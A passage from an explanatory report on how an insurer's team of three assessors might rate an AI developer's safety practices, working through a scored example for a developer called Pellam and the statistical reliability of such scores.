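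| 15:00–16:00 | They compare scores and discuss any topic on which two of them differ by two points or more |
| 16:00–17:00 | Each writes an overall judgment while a colleague outside the team calculates the score |

The assessors see 12 employees in total. An hour-long interview on eight topics leaves seven or eight minutes for each, so the assessors ask mostly about specific events. Pellam may correct factual errors on the second afternoon but doesn't see the scores. If it refuses without a good reason to produce a record, the assessors score the topic as if the record did not exist. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar rule for audits.

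Studies of hiring support the fixed questions and anchored scales, and studies in several fields support combining the ratings by formula. The assessors' errors are more independent when people are interviewed separately and each assessor scores alone.

Other choices are judgments. No study shows that eight topics are better than six for a developer, that 12 records are enough, or that assessors should see engineers before managers. The plan puts engineers first so that the assessors can ask managers about specific events the engineers have described. Another team might reasonably replace one of the eight topics with safety research.

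Rout and colleagues relied entirely on group discussion with the people who did the work, and their assessors agreed on ratings by consensus. This plan reverses both choices. Their method is faster, but it doesn't show how far the assessors would have agreed on their own. It also let one assessor lead the discussion while the other took notes. Pellam's assessors each have to do both, so the plan leaves half an hour after each interview.

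### The scores

Each assessor rates the eight topics from 1 to 5 on anchored scales. The formula averages all 24 ratings with equal weights, then converts the average to a 0–100 scale by subtracting 1, dividing by 4 and multiplying by 100.

It also has two minimum conditions, one for testing before release and one for the power to halt a release. If at least two assessors rate either topic 2 or lower, the overall score can't exceed 25, the equivalent of a 2 on the original scale. Requiring two assessors guards against one assessor's mistake. If each assessor had an independent 10% chance of wrongly giving such a low rating, at least two would do so about 3% of the time.

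Alaga and colleagues suggest another way to penalise weak areas, which is to multiply weighted scores for a framework's effectiveness, the company's adherence to it and outside assurance. But if the weights simply multiply the scores, they change every developer's result by the same factor and don't affect the ranking.

These are the scores the assessors entered before their discussion:

| Topic | Adeyemi | Brandt | Castillo | Average |
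|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| Testing before release (minimum condition) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Power to halt a release (minimum condition) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Safeguards on released models | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Response to incidents | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Handling of staff concerns | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Outside checks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
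| **Score out of 100** | **53** | **50** | **38** | **47** |

The ratings add up to 69, so the average is 69/24, or 2.875, and the score is 1.875/4 × 100, or about 47.

### One sharp disagreement

The assessors differ by two points or more only on the power to halt a release. Adeyemi and Brandt gave it a 4 because a written procedure gives the head of safety this power and one sampled record shows she delayed a launch in May. Castillo had seen the same documents but concluded that the procedure meant nothing, because both engineers she interviewed had told her that when the head of safety asked for a delay in February, the head of product launched anyway.

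Averaging the three ratings would have hidden a factual question that the assessors could still settle. They ask Pellam for the February emails and the date of the procedure. The emails confirm the engineers' account, but Pellam adopted the procedure in March, partly because of that dispute. Castillo's evidence was accurate but predated the procedure. The anchor for a 4 requires a written procedure and a dated record of its use, so she raises her rating to 4. In her written judgment, she says she still doubts that the head of safety would win a dispute over an important launch.

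The ratings now add up to 72, which gives an average of 3 and a final score of 50. The team also keeps the original ratings to measure agreement. If all three had interviewed the same staff together, they might never have heard about February, or they might all have given the topic a 1 before checking the date.

### A fact the form did not foresee

The sampled test reports show that Pellam uses one of its own models to grade its tests for biological and cyberattack capabilities, and that no person checks the grades. The form covers when the tests finished and who approved the release, but not who graded the tests.

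Castillo has already given testing a 2, so if either of the others lowered a 3 to a 2, the minimum condition would apply and Pellam's score would drop from 50 to 25.

The assessors leave the ratings alone. They are certain that the model graded the answers, but it may grade accurately, so they don't know what effect this had. They also never asked earlier developers about grading, so marking down only Pellam would make the scores harder to compare. They recommend that people regrade 50 of the answers, and they add a question about grading to the form for the next round.

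A reader who saw only the 50 would miss all this. The written judgments therefore appear on the same page as the score, but don't change it. Castillo's reads:

> I would not rely on the results of Pellam's biological and cyberattack tests until people have regraded a sample. The head of safety has delayed one minor launch under the new procedure. This judgment expires at the next major release, or sooner if she leaves.

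The insurer can use the score to compare Pellam with other developers, and the holistic judgment to decide what to ask for before offering cover. Leaving the ratings unchanged is also a judgment, and an insurer mainly worried about a biological attack might prefer to wait for the regrading before using the score.

### How precise the score is

If the insurer repeated the assessment with different assessors, employees and records, Pellam would probably not get exactly 50 again. The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of such errors, in the same units as the score. Harvill (1991), in *Standard Error of Measurement*, gives the usual formula:

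standard error = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose scores across developers have a standard deviation of 15 points and a reliability of 0.70. The standard error is then 15 × √0.30, or about 8 points. If Pellam's average over many repeated assessments were 50, about two thirds of those assessments would score it between 42 and 58, and 95% would score it between 34 and 66.

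People often reverse this and say Pellam's true score has a 95% chance of lying between 34 and 66. Harvill accepts this as a rough guide, but the best estimate of a true score is closer to the group's average than the observed score is. If developers averaged 40, the estimate for Pellam would be 40 + 0.70 × 10 = 47.

A comparison of two developers contains errors from both scores, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 11.6 points. For a gap to be clear at the 95% level, it must be at least

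1.96 × 11.6 = 23 points

If another developer scored 62, the insurer would have little reason to treat it as safer than Pellam, because the scores of two equally good developers would differ by 12 points or more about 30% of the time. A common shortcut is to treat two scores as different if bands of one standard error on each side of them don't overlap. That requires a gap of only about 16 points, which two equally good developers would reach about 16% of the time.

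The 23-point rule is also meant for two developers that the insurer chose in advance to compare. Twelve developers form 66 pairs, so even if all twelve were equally good, about three pairs would seem clearly different by the rule.

### Where the 0.70 comes from

The reliability of 0.70 is taken from hiring, where it is the Spearman–Brown estimate for three interviewers who meet an applicant separately and each have a reliability of 0.44. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for assessors of AI developers.

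Medical education gives an idea of how far off it could be. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies and reports agreement between examiners of 0.47 to 0.82 for structured oral exams. The gap needed would be 30 points if the reliability of Pellam's score were 0.47, and 18 points if it were 0.82.

The spread of 15 points is also an assumption. The twelve overall scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* have a standard deviation of about 8, so with a reliability of 0.70, a clear gap on that scale would be 12 points. On any scale, a reliability of 0.70 means that two developers' scores must differ by about 1.5 standard deviations for the gap to be clear. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 28% of pairs differ by that much.

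Even a correct standard error is an average, so it may not be accurate for Pellam. Harvill describes research on school tests in which the error was largest in the middle of the scale, often more than twice its smallest value. Something similar probably happens with ratings, because assessors have less room to disagree about a developer that deserves a 1 on everything. Pellam's score of 50 is in the middle of the scale, so its standard error may well exceed 8 points.

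Lee and Harris (2025) stress in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that anyone measuring reliability must decide what would change if the assessment were repeated. Pellam's assessors interviewed different people but read the same 12 records, so an unlucky draw of records could have misled all three, and comparing their scores wouldn't reveal it.

Before the discussion, the three assessors' totals had a standard deviation of about 8 points. The reliability figure borrowed from job interviews implies a standard deviation of about 14 points for a single assessor's errors. The team may have been more consistent than job interviewers, but three totals are too few to tell.

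### More assessors or more time

The table shows how precision changes with team size and available time, holding the real differences between developers constant. The hours include reading.

| Team | Hours | Reliability | Standard error | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 18 | 0.44 | 14 | 39 |
| Three assessors | 54 | 0.70 | 8 | 23 |
| Seven assessors | 126 | 0.85 | 5 | 15 |
| Three assessors, half the time and topics | 27 | 0.54 | 12 | 32 |

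A single assessor could tell apart only very different developers. Seven assessors would be much more precise, but they would need 28 interviews at Pellam under the same plan. Three are probably enough for an insurer that only wants to know whether Pellam is closer to the best or the worst developers.

The last row assumes that the Spearman–Brown formula works for topics as it does for assessors. Two results from medical training suggest that it does. *Changes in postgraduate medical education and training in clinical radiology* reports that the reliability of an oral exam rises from 0.50 after one hour to 0.82 after four, close to the 0.80 that the formula predicts. In *Reliability and acceptability of six station multiple mini-interviews*, going from six short interviews to four lowers reliability from 0.80 to 0.73, as the formula predicts.

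### What to drop first

A team with half the time could have all three assessors rate four topics, or keep all eight and have fewer people rate each one. Hissbach, Sehner and colleagues (2014), in *Cutting costs of multiple mini-interviews*, provide figures for comparing these options. In 2010, Hamburg's medical school tested 193 applicants at nine five-minute stations, each with its own raters, usually two. The researchers split the variance in ratings into 0.21 for lasting differences between applicants, 0.38 for how well each applicant coped with particular stations, and 0.48 for raters' reactions to particular applicants and other error. With the same number of raters at every station, reliability is:

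0.21 / (0.21 + 0.38/stations + 0.48/total ratings)

If stations stand for topics and raters for assessors, the formula gives these results:

| Design | Total ratings | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Four topics, three assessors on each | 12 | 0.61 |
| Eight topics, one assessor on each | 8 | 0.66 |
| Eight topics, three assessors on each | 24 | 0.76 |
| Eight topics, seven assessors on each | 56 | 0.79 |
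| Twelve topics, one assessor on each | 12 | 0.75 |

Covering eight topics once is more reliable than covering four topics three times, and takes fewer ratings. *A generalizability study of the medical judgment vignettes interview* similarly found that adding topics raised reliability, and that a clear scoring guide reduced the need for several judges per topic.

The assessors at Pellam should therefore first drop the second and third ratings on the six topics without a minimum condition. All three would still rate testing and the power to halt a release, where one mistake can halve the score. This leaves 12 ratings instead of 24. Adapting the Hamburg formula to the uneven number of ratings per topic gives a reliability of 0.68, compared with 0.61 for dropping four topics.

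The real advantage would probably be smaller, because each station in Hamburg had different raters, while an assessor who likes Pellam may be generous on every topic she covers. The team would also lose its only warning of a disagreement on those six topics.

If time is still short, the team should cut the manager interviews next. Managers are more likely than engineers to repeat what the documents already say, though this is a judgment that no study has tested. The team should keep the random records because they are the best check on what both groups say. The assessors should also still score separately, since this takes only an hour and provides the evidence of how far they agree.

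Rushing the writing of the form is a poor way to save time. Hissbach and colleagues estimate that developing, testing and revising one station and its score sheet took about 40 staff hours. At that rate, eight topics would take 320 hours, about six times as long as the assessment of Pellam. Spread over twelve developers, that is about 27 hours each. An insurer that will assess only one developer should instead borrow an existing form and test its wording on a few sample cases.
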